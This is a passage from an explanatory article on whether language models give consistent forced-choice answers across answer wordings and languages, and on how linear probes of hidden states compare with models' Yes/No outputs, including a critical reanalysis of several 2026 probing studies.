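# Consistency of forced-choice answers in language models across answer wordings and languages

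## How a model gives a forced-choice answer

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers often test these models with forced-choice questions, which a model must answer by picking from a fixed set, such as Yes or No, True or False, or A or B. They use these questions because a short script can mark thousands of answers, while an essay needs a human reader or a second model. The words or symbols the model can choose from are called the answer vocabulary, and testers tend to pick it for convenience.

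Take one fact and three ways of asking about it:

- Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Answer Yes or No.
- Canberra is the capital of Australia. True or False?
- Which is correct? A. Canberra is the capital of Australia. B. Canberra is not the capital of Australia.

In each version, one answer means that Canberra is the capital and the other means that it is not. Someone who knows the capital will get all three right, and someone who has to guess has no obvious reason to change the guess when "Yes" is replaced by "True". A newcomer would expect the same of a model.

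Models often answer differently when the answer wording changes. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 300 school arithmetic problems, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether that answer was right. In the comparison described here, every proposed answer was correct. The model affirmed 75.67% of them when the prompt ended with "True or False" and 49.00% when it ended with "Yes or No". When the prompt also told the model to solve the problem first, the figures were 80.33% and 80.00%. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so these figures are no guide to current models. Because the correct verdict was always affirmative, the 27-point drop may reflect a weaker tendency to write "Yes" than "True" rather than a difference in arithmetic.

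### From the prompt to a probability

Following the Canberra question through a model shows how the choice of word can matter. First, a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Adding a space or changing a capital can change the token number. In Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, the letter "D" is token 35, but the same letter with a space in front is token 423. This example comes from *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how testers handle that space. Similarly, "Yes", " yes" and "YES" have different token numbers. Any similarity in how the model treats them comes from training.

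The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, typically several thousand) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the computation as a running sum. At layer $\ell$ two components each add something to the vector $h$:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

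Attention adds information from other positions in the text to the vector at each position. The MLP, a small network, then transforms each resulting vector, $h'_\ell$, separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

Each position in a chatbot's model can draw only on itself and on earlier positions, so only the last token of the prompt (perhaps the colon after "Answer") can draw on the whole prompt. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, a study that compares hidden states with Yes/No answers, Ding and Zhang (2026) take all their measurements at this last token, because the model computes the next token from the final hidden state there.

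The last step is the output layer. It holds one vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and multiplies each of them with the final hidden state $h_L$ to get a score, or logit, $z_v = w_v \cdot h_L$. (Models also rescale the hidden state first, which the formula leaves out.) Exponentials then turn the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

*JET* (2026), a method for scoring candidate answers, makes explicit that the sum runs over the full vocabulary. Every token therefore gets some probability, even if it makes no sense as an answer.

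Suppose the model gives "Yes" a score of 3 and "No" a score of 2, and the exponentials of all the other scores add up to 72.5.

| Next token | Score | Exponential of score | Probability over all tokens | Probability over Yes and No only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.0 | 20.1 | 20.1% | 73.1% |
| No | 2.0 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 26.9% |
| Everything else | | 72.5 | 72.5% | |

The right-hand column comes from renormalising over the candidates: drop every other token, then divide what remains by its new total. This is common practice. *Mind the Gap* does it for option letters, and Ding and Zhang do it for Yes and No when they examine how firmly a model commits to one of them. With two candidates the result depends only on the difference between their scores:

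$$p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{Yes or No}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})}}$$

Renormalising never changes which candidate wins, but it can make a weak preference look firm. The same 73% would result whether Yes and No together held 99% of the probability or 0.01%. Renormalising also hides where the remaining probability went. Suppose 30 of the missing 72.5 percentage points were on " no", in lower case with a space. From the same run, an evaluator who looks up only "Yes" and "No" would record a Yes, while one who adds up the spellings of each word would find 37.4% for no against 20.1% for yes and record a No.

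The effect also occurs in real models, though it is usually smaller than in this made-up case. *Mind the Gap* tested 15 models on prompts ending in "Answer:", reading either the option letter alone or the letter with a space before it. On MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.47% the first way and 63.93% the second, and the choice changed which model ranked first. The largest difference was about 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on a different test.

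### What instruction tuning changes

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in running text. The resulting base model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with another question, as an exam paper would. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable responses, which moves probability towards tokens that begin an answer. The shift is large enough that *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) excludes instruction-tuned models from its experiments, on the grounds that the altered next-token probabilities would confound the analysis.

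This training teaches a model, among other things, to pick a letter from a list, and the model can lose that ability. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for each of 150 people, using raw text from web pages the person had visited, with no questions and answers. On a small control set of four-option questions, these versions did no better than chance when the researchers read the probabilities of the letters A to D. When they scored the text of each option instead, the versions chose correctly 70 to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the original model and 25% for guessing. Someone who looked only at the letters would have concluded that the extra training had destroyed the model's ability to answer these questions.

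An instruction-tuned model's answers also depend on the prompt's layout. Developers train these models with a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens that separate the user's words from the model's. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that a faulty template bundled with a downloaded copy of a model lowered accuracy by 4.76 points on multiple-choice questions and 5.81 points on free-form ones, even though the questions were unchanged.

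### Where to read the answer

An evaluator can take a model's answer from its written reply, from the next-token probabilities or from a hidden state.

A user sees the written reply. To produce it, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. The evaluator then looks for a Yes or a No in it. If the model reasons before it answers, as GPT-3.5 did when Song and colleagues told it to solve the problem first, the Yes or No may come many tokens into the reply, in which case the first token is not an answer.

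An evaluator can compare the next-token probabilities of the candidate answers at the end of the prompt, as in the table above, without having the model write anything. This requires access that companies do not always give. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, notes that OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, while Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5 offered nothing comparable. Hidden states are even harder to get because outside researchers need the model's weights, so nearly all outside research on hidden states uses openly released models, which are rarely the strongest of their time.

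Why would anyone look in a hidden state, when the model computes its answer from one anyway? The formula for the scores gives the reason. The difference between the scores for Yes and No is

$$z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}} = (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot h_L$$

so the choice between the two words depends on the final hidden state along a single direction. A vector of several thousand numbers has room for a great deal that has no effect on this one comparison. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), earlier research has established that hidden states do contain information beyond what the next-token predictions show.

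The usual tool for finding such information is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a yes/no label it computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_\ell + b)}}$$

which has the same form as the renormalised probability of Yes. Two things differ. The probe may read an earlier layer, and its direction $w$ comes from the researcher's labelled examples, whereas the model's own direction comes from the output layer. Training means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average prediction error on $N$ examples with correct labels $y_i$ (1 for yes, 0 for no):

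$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the sample.

Such accidents are a serious risk. One of Ding and Zhang's probes had 160 training prompts, and a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can fit almost any labelling of 160 points, including a random one. A probe's score on its training items therefore shows very little, so researchers test it on new items. Ding and Zhang trained their main probe on causal questions whose stated evidence agrees with everyday belief, then tested it without further training on anti-commonsense items, where the evidence supports the answer that everyday belief would reject. When they split one set of questions for training and testing, they kept each question on the same side as its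 reversed twin ("does X cause Y?" and "does Y cause X?"), because training on one would have leaked the answer to the other. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and measure how much better the real probe does.

On the anti-commonsense items the probe was right far more often than the model's own Yes or No. Ding and Zhang found this in a base model too, so instruction tuning cannot be the whole cause. But a successful probe shows only that a simple classifier can recover the answer from the hidden state. Barez and colleagues stress that the later layers may never use that information, and that the probe may have picked up some other property that correlates with the right answer.

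### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. Consistency is the share of items on which it gives the same verdict when the wording changes. The evaluator first matches up the answer words, so that "Yes" and "True" count as the same verdict. Comparing accuracies is a poor way to measure consistency, as four invented results show.

| Statement | Correct verdict | Answer with Yes/No | Answer with True/False |
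|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | affirm | Yes | True |
| The Moon is larger than the Earth | deny | No | False |
| Mercury is closer to the Sun than Venus | affirm | Yes | False |
| Spiders are insects | deny | Yes | False |

Both wordings score three out of four, but their verdicts disagree on the last two items, half of the set. Listing only 75% for each would suggest that the wording made no difference. Because only two verdicts are possible, one wording is right and the other wrong whenever they disagree. Equal scores mean only that each wording is right in the same number of these cases. Two wordings that are each 75% accurate can disagree on anywhere from none to half of the items, and two that are each 50% accurate can disagree on all of them.

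*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses a measure that works for any number of wordings. For item $i$, count how often each answer $y$ occurs, and divide the largest count by the number of wordings:

$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

In the table above, $C_i$ is 1 for the first two items and 0.5 for the others. With two wordings and two verdicts, $C_i$ cannot fall below 0.5, so an average of 0.75 is only halfway between the lowest and highest possible values.

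Real tests show the same masking. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases, once as multiple choice and once as free response. The models passed 8 of the 42 multiple-choice trials and 12 of the 42 free-response trials. The net difference was only four, but sixteen verdicts changed between the formats, ten from fail to pass and six from pass to fail. The sample is small (the 95% interval for the share of changed verdicts is 25 to 53%), and removing the options is a bigger change than replacing "Yes" with "True".

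Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, worked on a much larger scale, with 11,842 source questions rewritten into four formats. On their test items, the model GLM4-9B scored 47.7% on multiple choice, 62.6% on true/false, 24.8% on fill-in-the-blank and 26.6% on open questions. It solved 76.7% of the items in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the share solved in all four formats can't exceed the 24.8% solved in the hardest one, and lucky guesses at true/false inflate the 76.7%. If success in each format were independent of success in the others, the model would have solved about 2% of the items in all four. Its actual 12.1% is roughly midway between 2% and the 24.8% maximum.

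High consistency alone does not show that a model answers well. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested models on medical questions. Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent, at 0.845 to 0.888 depending on the question set, but also the least accurate, at 33.0 to 43.5%. Llama 3.2 changed its answers more often but was 49.0 to 65.0% accurate. Similarly, a model that affirmed every statement would be perfectly consistent but right only about half the time on a balanced test.

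## Measuring the gap between the hidden state and the answer

A model that changes its verdict with the wording disagrees with itself from one prompt to the next. Disagreement can also arise within a single prompt, when a linear probe finds one answer in the hidden state and the model gives the other. Ding and Zhang measure this as a difference between two accuracies:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{probe}}(\ell^*) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{out}}$$

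$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{out}}$ is the share of items on which the model gives the right answer more probability than the wrong one. $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{probe}}(\ell^*)$ is the share on which a probe at layer $\ell^*$ picks the right answer. The readout-output gap, Δ, is the probe's accuracy minus the model's, so a Δ of 0.5 means the probe gets 50 more items right per 100 than the model. The subtraction makes sense only if both accuracies refer to the same questions and the same correct answers, which is in doubt in this experiment.

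### The "Causal Tongue-Tie" experiment

The items come from CLadder, which *Caliper* (2026), a study of causal reasoning tests, describes as roughly 10,000 yes/no questions about cause and effect. Each question follows a short text that supplies the evidence. In an anti-commonsense item the text might stipulate, for instance, that smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang used 80 of these items and proceeded as follows:

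1. They paired each question of the form "does X cause Y?" with its reversal, "does Y cause X?".
2. They ran the model on the prompts and saved the hidden state at the last token, at every fourth layer.
3. They trained a probe on commonsense items (80 questions and their 80 reversals) and then froze its weights.
4. They applied the frozen probe to the anti-commonsense items.
5. They read the model's probabilities for Yes and No and took the larger as its answer.

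They did this for nine instruction-tuned models. The number in each name below is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Answer accuracy | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.969 | 0.350 | 0.619 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.994 | 0.475 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.988 | 0.463 | 0.525 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.994 | 0.525 | 0.469 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.487 | 0.506 |
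| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.981 | 0.487 | 0.494 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.975 | 0.475 | 0.500 |

The probe is nearly perfect in every case, while the accuracy of the answers is close to chance. With 80 items, the uncertainty on each answer accuracy is roughly ±0.11, so only the smallest model differs clearly from 0.5, and it scores below it. Making the model 144 times larger doesn't close the gap. Two base models showed the same gap. The probe scored 0.994 on Qwen2.5 7B and 1.000 on the 14B version, while answer accuracy was 0.512 for both.

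Ding and Zhang conclude that the hidden state encodes the answer the evidence supports, while the Yes or No answer reverts to common sense. Their figures do not fit the claim about common sense. The commonsense answer is by definition wrong on an anti-commonsense item, so a model that reverted to it would score near 0 rather than near 0.5. Qwen2.5 7B also did not do much better when evidence and common sense agreed, scoring 0.537 on the commonsense items. The models differ mainly in which word they prefer. The correct answer was Yes on 47.5% of the items, but Qwen2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B answered Yes to every item, and Qwen2.5 32B answered Yes to only 19%. The models seem to fail to answer these questions in Yes/No form, regardless of what the commonsense answer is.

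### What the controls rule out

Most of the paper's checks concern the probe, which could have succeeded for uninteresting reasons.

Ding and Zhang describe their choice of layer $\ell^*$ in two different ways. In the main text, they chose it using commonsense items only. In an appendix, they chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the anti-commonsense items, which are also the test items, and choosing on the test items inflates the score. The inflation must be small and cannot account for a gap of 0.5, because the probe scored at least 0.919 on every model at layer 8, which they fixed before searching for the best layer, and at least 0.981 at layer 16.

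The probe might also be memorising cause-effect pairs. As a control task, Ding and Zhang gave each pair a random label, trained probes on those labels, and repeated this 20 times per model. These control probes averaged 0.64 to 0.69, against 0.98 or more for the real ones. They probably beat 0.5 because 13 of the 31 types of cause-effect pair occur in both the training and the test items, so a memorised label sometimes applies to a test item. The control shows that memorising pairs is not enough to match the real probes' scores. But it gives a question and its reversal the same random label, so it doesn't test whether the real probes simply tell the two apart.

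A third check passes intermediate hidden states directly through the model's output layer, as if they were final. Yes/No answers obtained this way scored 0.500 to 0.583, with Yes items and No items weighted equally. So at those depths, whatever the probe detects does not lie along the direction that separates "Yes" from "No". This is only mild evidence of a hidden answer, because training fits the output layer to final states, not intermediate ones.

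None of this shows that the model uses what the probe finds. To test whether it does, Ding and Zhang intervened in layer 27, the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B. They computed the main direction along which the hidden states of a question and its reversal differ, removed it, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities still differed between the two. On 30 pairs, the difference shrank by 96.3%, while removing a random direction changed it by 0.7%. A large drop would be expected whatever the direction means, because the direction was chosen to separate the pairs and only a rescaling and the output layer follow layer 27. When they instead shifted the hidden state along this direction, accuracy stayed between 0.487 and 0.512, compared with 0.500 without the shift.

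Replacing the whole hidden state had a larger effect. Ding and Zhang took 42 anti-commonsense items that the model had answered wrongly and replaced each item's final hidden state with one from a commonsense item that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers. Using a random donor's state corrected 13, and using the item's own state, as a check on the procedure, corrected none. They take this as evidence that the state is causally sufficient to flip more than half of the wrong answers.

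The result probably means much less. After a full swap at the last layer, nothing of the original question is left at the position that produces the answer, so the model should give the donor's answer. The swap then corrects an error whenever the two questions have the same right answer, which will often happen by coincidence when there are only two possible answers. The swap corrected 24 of 42 errors, or 57%, with a 95% interval of 43 to 71% that includes 50%. The random donors may have done worse because this model favours Yes. Most of its errors are then wrong Yeses, which a donor that also produces a Yes cannot correct. The same swap at a middle layer would be more informative because later layers would still process the swapped state.

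### Whether the probe and the answer have the same label

Ding and Zhang acknowledge as a limitation that the probe's direction label is partly confounded with question format. If every forward question had one label and every reversed question the other, a probe could score perfectly by detecting whether the question names the two terms in the same order as the text, without using any evidence. The random-label control cannot detect this shortcut.

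A more basic problem is that the probe and the answers seem to have been scored on different numbers of items. All the answer accuracies are possible on 80 items, but six of the nine probe accuracies are not. A score of 0.994, for example, fits 159 out of 160 but is impossible on 80, where 79 right answers give 0.988 and 80 give 1.000. All nine probe accuracies are possible on 160 items, which is the number of questions if each one comes with its reversal.

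The labels seem to differ too. A set of questions and their reversals would have the "forward" label on exactly half, but the correct answer in the Yes/No test was Yes for 38 of 80 questions (47.5%). In a separate analysis, Ding and Zhang asked the model the forward question for each of the 80 items, to which the right answer is always Yes. The main experiment therefore probably scores the model against CLadder's own Yes/No answers and the probe against the direction of the question. If so, Δ subtracts the accuracy on one task from the accuracy on another, and it could be near 0.5 without disagreement on any question.

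This is an inference from rounded figures, and the original data could overturn it. Ding and Zhang state that a public release includes the probe's score and the Yes/No probabilities for every item, which would make the inference easy to check by scoring both on the same questions and labels.

Ding and Zhang base their claim about the hidden state on a cleaner set of items rather than on the main experiment. They wrote six families of 24 short texts each, covering cases such as X causing Y, X and Y sharing a common cause, and the two merely occurring together. On Qwen2.5 14B, the probe was right on every item, and the model answered Yes to every item with a direct cause and No to every other. Mistral 7B did the same, so Δ was 0 with the confound under control. When Ding and Zhang held two of the families out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 0.083 while the model's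 answers stayed perfect, which makes Δ strongly negative.

The probe is also sensitive to how the question is worded. Ding and Zhang rewrote the 80 items in five templates, including a shorter one, a passive one and one in Chinese. Probes trained and tested on the same template scored at least 0.963, and Δ ranged from 0.262 to 0.456 across templates. But probes trained on one template and tested on the others averaged only 0.672.

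| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Short | 0.956 |
| Passive | Indirect | 0.938 |
| Short | Original | 0.838 |
| Passive | Original | 0.500 |
| Short | Passive | 0.500 |

If the hidden state held the answer in one general form, a probe that had learned that form should have worked on other templates. Ding and Zhang call the result fragile and describe the direction as conditioned on the template. Alternatively, each probe may learn whatever marks the reversed question in its own template. Transfer to CounterBench, a causal test with made-up words, depended on the layer. Accuracy on two sets of questions was 0.844 and 0.913 at layer 24, but only 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16. Ding and Zhang picked layer 24 after seeing the results, but 0.913 is unlikely to be an accident, so at least some of what the probe detects does not depend on CLadder's vocabulary.

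### The knowledge-prediction gap on multiple-choice questions

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, avoided the problem of mismatched labels by comparing probes and models on the same questions with the same options. They trained two linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer. A knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and a prediction probe predicts the model's choice. The prediction probe was often more than 90% accurate, so the hidden state contains the model's upcoming choice and, in many cases, the correct option too.

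Besides the difference in accuracy, Park and colleagues used two measures of how far the knowledge probe and the model diverge. Let $p_K(i)$ be the probability that the knowledge probe gives to option $i$, and $p_M(i)$ the probability that the model gives it. Agreement is the share of questions on which both have the same favourite option. Divergence also takes confidence into account:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_K) = \sum_i p_M(i)\,\log\frac{p_M(i)}{p_K(i)}$$

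The gap is zero when the model and the probe assign the same probabilities to the options, and it grows as the model puts more probability on options to which the probe assigns low probability. Gaps can be compared only between tests with the same number of options.

To reduce option bias, they tried 32 prompt formats, kept the one that gave the most even spread of answers, and presented each question with its options in several orders. The table shows six of their eleven sets of questions.

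| Test | Qwen2.5 7B accuracy | Probe's gain (points) | Agreement | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Probe's gain (points) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 61.8% | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 84.0% | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% |
| BBQ-Religion (religious stereotypes) | 79.6% | +0.7 | 98.5% | 67.6% | +10.6 | 79.1% |
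| GSM8k (school arithmetic) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 60.3% | 32.6% | +4.1 | 53.7% |
| MMLU STEM (science exams) | 65.2% | +0.2 | 89.7% | 54.7% | +0.2 | 91.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 98.5% | 85.0% | +0.2 | 98.0% |

On ordinary knowledge questions, the probe finds almost nothing beyond what is in the model's answer. Qwen2.5 7B gets about a third of the MMLU STEM questions wrong, and so does the probe. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that the hidden state generally contains the right answer when the model gives a wrong one.

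A probe can often disagree with the model without being much more accurate. On GSM8k, the probe and Qwen2.5 7B chose different options on almost 40% of questions, yet the probe's accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points higher. The probe can have been right and the model wrong on at most 21% of the questions, and in that case the model was right and the probe wrong on nearly 19%. The setting also puts the model at a disadvantage, because it has to pick an option without working the problem out. The same model scored 91.6% on GSM8k when it could write a free-form reply.

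The large gaps come from tests of misconceptions and stereotypes. Park and colleagues suggest that models are biased toward definite answers over saying that the question can't be settled. About half of the BBQ questions have "undetermined" as the correct option. Llama 3.1 8B chose it on 13 to 27% of questions, and the knowledge probes chose it on 38 to 51%. This difference fits their explanation, but it could also arise if a probe had learned from the test that "undetermined" is often right. The BBQ-Age probe was trained on 8,832 labelled examples from the same test, while the model had no such examples in its prompt.

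Park and colleagues then built a method, KAPPA, that pushes the model towards the knowledge probe's verdict while it runs. Write $s_K$ for the knowledge probe's scores for the options, $s_P$ for the prediction probe's scores, and $W_P$ for the prediction probe's weights. KAPPA makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the scores $\alpha s_K$:

$$h' = h + W_P\,(W_P^\top W_P)^{-1}\,(\alpha s_K - s_P)$$

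Setting $\alpha = 1$ makes the two sets of scores equal. The experiments used $\alpha = 30$ when changing one layer and $\alpha = 10$ when changing several, which considerably amplified the knowledge probe's output. With changes to six layers, TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 56.7% to 73.5% for Llama 3.1 8B (the probe scored 76.3%) and from 58.8% to 64.1% for Qwen2.5 7B (the probe scored 80.1%). On GSM8k, Qwen's accuracy rose by less than two points.

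KAPPA shows that changing these hidden states changes the answers. It is less clear whether the method releases knowledge the model already had, since it inserts the output of a classifier trained on correct labels. Accuracy would rise wherever that classifier is better than the model, for whatever reason. Tests outside the training format are more informative, and the gains on them are smaller. When Park and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA probes to free-form answers from Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2%. Most probes did little for other datasets. However, the TruthfulQA probes raised agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.72 points even though the two tests label their options differently, so those probes must have learned something more general than a preference for a symbol.

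The size of any gap also depends on which output the hidden state is compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) scored each answer by its position along a single direction in the hidden state, which they estimated from 50 labelled questions. On ARC-Challenge, this was 9.7 to 22.1 points more accurate than the model's output for three small models, whereas Park and colleagues found almost no gap for two larger ones. But Armstrong and colleagues based the model's output on the probability of each option's full text, which picked the right option only 35.0 to 44.4% of the time. They have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

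### What a successful probe shows

Four explanations of a positive gap are in play, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model has the answer and its output fails to express it | The probe beats every measure taken from the output, on the same labels, and keeps doing so when the wording changes |
| The output contains the answer, but the cut-off between Yes and No is in the wrong place | The difference between the Yes and No scores ranks the items well, and moving the cut-off repairs the answers |
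| The hidden state contains information that the model does not use | Removing the information at an earlier layer leaves the answers as they were |
| The probe has learned something else | A classifier that sees only the text does as well, or the probe fails when the format changes |

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that the model's cut-off between Yes and No is misplaced. They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained a single edit that made them invalid. The model answered Yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. They then ranked the conclusions by the difference between the model's scores for Yes and No. A valid conclusion ranked above an invalid one in 88.7% of comparisons (an AUC of 0.887), where chance would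 give 50%. A probe tested on logical structures absent from its training data reached 96.4%.

Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the output. Yes usually outscored No by more for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one, but it always outscored No, so the answer never changed. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the cut-off of zero with a single fitted one, accuracy rose from 50 to 81%. In the 4B and 8B versions of the model, the probe's advantage over the score difference shrank to 0.010 and 0.008 in AUC. These advantages are small but probably not zero, so some information seems to get lost between the hidden state and the output.

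A misplaced cut-off could explain Ding and Zhang's results for the two models that answered Yes to everything, because their accuracy doesn't depend on how they ranked the items. It cannot fully explain the results for others. Qwen2.5 7B answered Yes on 70% of the 80 items, of which 38 had Yes as the correct answer. If its scores had ranked the items perfectly, it would have made 18 errors and scored 77.5%, but it scored 50%. Qwen2.5 32B answered Yes on 19% and scored 49%, whereas a perfect ranking would have given 71%. Either the Yes/No scores of these models rank the items poorly, or the probe and the answers have different labels. Calculating the AUC of the score difference on the probe's own labels would show which explanation is right.

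Villuri and colleagues also show how to test whether a probe has learned something else. They trained one on the conclusions alone, without the premises. Its AUC was 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, so much of the signal came from how plausible a conclusion sounded on its own. For invalid conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so part of the signal did depend on the premises. The signal in their experiment was weak through layer 4 and levelled off by layer 16, as one would expect of a judgment that takes several steps to compute. On Ding and Zhang's commonsense items, the probe already scored 0.988 at layer 4 of Qwen2.5 7B. Word order could plausibly be available that early, but a verdict that depends on weighing the evidence in a text would be more surprising there. This is only a hint, because the two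 experiments used different models and tasks.

Researchers who use probes for a related purpose, predicting whether a model's answer will turn out to be wrong, have found that simpler information accounts for much of their success:

- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence of the output removed 60.3% of the probe's signal on average across 14 models. Measures taken from the output could not recover the rest.
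- In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), hidden states added between 0.0016 and 0.0596 to the AUC of a detector that already had the output. The largest gains came on multiple-choice questions, and all four intervals excluded zero.
- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for correctness beat features of the prompt, such as the question's topic and difficulty, by about 3 points at most. On one subset of questions it did worse.

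The last of these also gives a reason to expect weak results. The hidden state has to contain the model's decision about whether to refuse, but it need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that also depends on the world. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) only partly confirmed earlier findings that hidden states encode whether a statement is true, and probes generalised poorly to statements that resembled the models' own output.

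The possibility that a model holds information without using it is the hardest to distinguish from a failure of expression, because both predict an accurate probe and a wrong answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model named the wrong candidate out of about 50, a probe on its final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time. The paper describes the value as "present but not used". The probe's accuracy establishes that the value is present, but showing that the model does not use it requires an intervention.

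Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, used both probes and interventions to study five kinds of yes/no judgment. They trained probes on the tokens of the text that the model had to judge and on the tokens of its answer. Changing the prompt's layout moved probe accuracy by at most 0.7 points on the text and by up to 2.2 on the answer. Probe accuracy on the answer tokens correlated with the model's own accuracy (0.62), while probe accuracy on the text did not (−0.15). Blocking all later tokens from attending to the instruction made the answers worse and left less of the relevant information in the answer tokens, but blocking only the text tokens changed little. A model can thus hold much the same information about a text under several prompts and still answer differently, so an accurate probe on the text is a poor guide to what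 the model will do.

A more decisive experiment would combine these methods. Researchers would train a probe on one set of questions and wordings, check that it beats both the Yes/No score difference and a text-only classifier on another set, and then alter the information it detects at a middle layer. If the answers changed accordingly, the model would be using that information, and the failure would lie in how it converts the information into a Yes or a No. If the probe passed the checks but the answers did not change, the information would be present but unused. Neither Ding and Zhang nor Park and colleagues ran the full experiment, although KAPPA comes close on the last step.

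## How the gap changes with the answer words

Most of these experiments measured the gap with a single answer vocabulary. If a hidden state contains the right verdict and the model fails only in putting it into words, different words should produce a gap of a different size. Ding and Zhang appear to be the only researchers who have tested this. Their test is small, with one model (the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B) and the 80 anti-commonsense items of their main experiment. The question was always whether a cause, c, produces an effect, e, and the prompt ended in one of four ways:

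- Yes/No: "Answer (Yes or No):"
- True/False: "Answer (True or False):"
- Chinese: the same choice in Chinese, between *shi* (yes) and *fou* (no)
- A/B: "Which is more plausible", with the options "A. Yes, c causes e" and "B. No, c does not cause e"

| Answer wording | Right answers out of 80 | Accuracy | 95% interval | Average probability of the right answer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | 15 | 0.188 | 0.100 to 0.263 | 0.193 | 0.783 |
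| Chinese *shi/fou* | 23 | 0.288 | 0.188 to 0.388 | 0.376 | 0.683 |
| True/False | 26 | 0.325 | 0.225 to 0.425 | 0.331 | 0.645 |
| A/B | 30 | 0.375 | 0.275 to 0.475 | 0.380 | 0.595 |

Ding and Zhang used a probe accuracy of about 0.97 throughout, so the accuracy of the answers is 0.97 minus the gap. In the caption, they call True/False the most accurate form, at 0.325, but the A/B gap of 0.595 implies a higher accuracy of 0.375. This error doesn't affect their conclusion that the gap is not specific to Yes/No, since it is large in all four forms.

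The order of the four is less certain. The interval for Yes/No overlaps those for Chinese and True/False and ends just below the one for A/B. The other three all overlap one another. Comparing intervals is a crude test here, because every wording was used on the same 80 items and what matters is how many verdicts changed. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study of how presentation affects models' answers, splits a change in accuracy into two parts:

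$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{old}} = B - H$$

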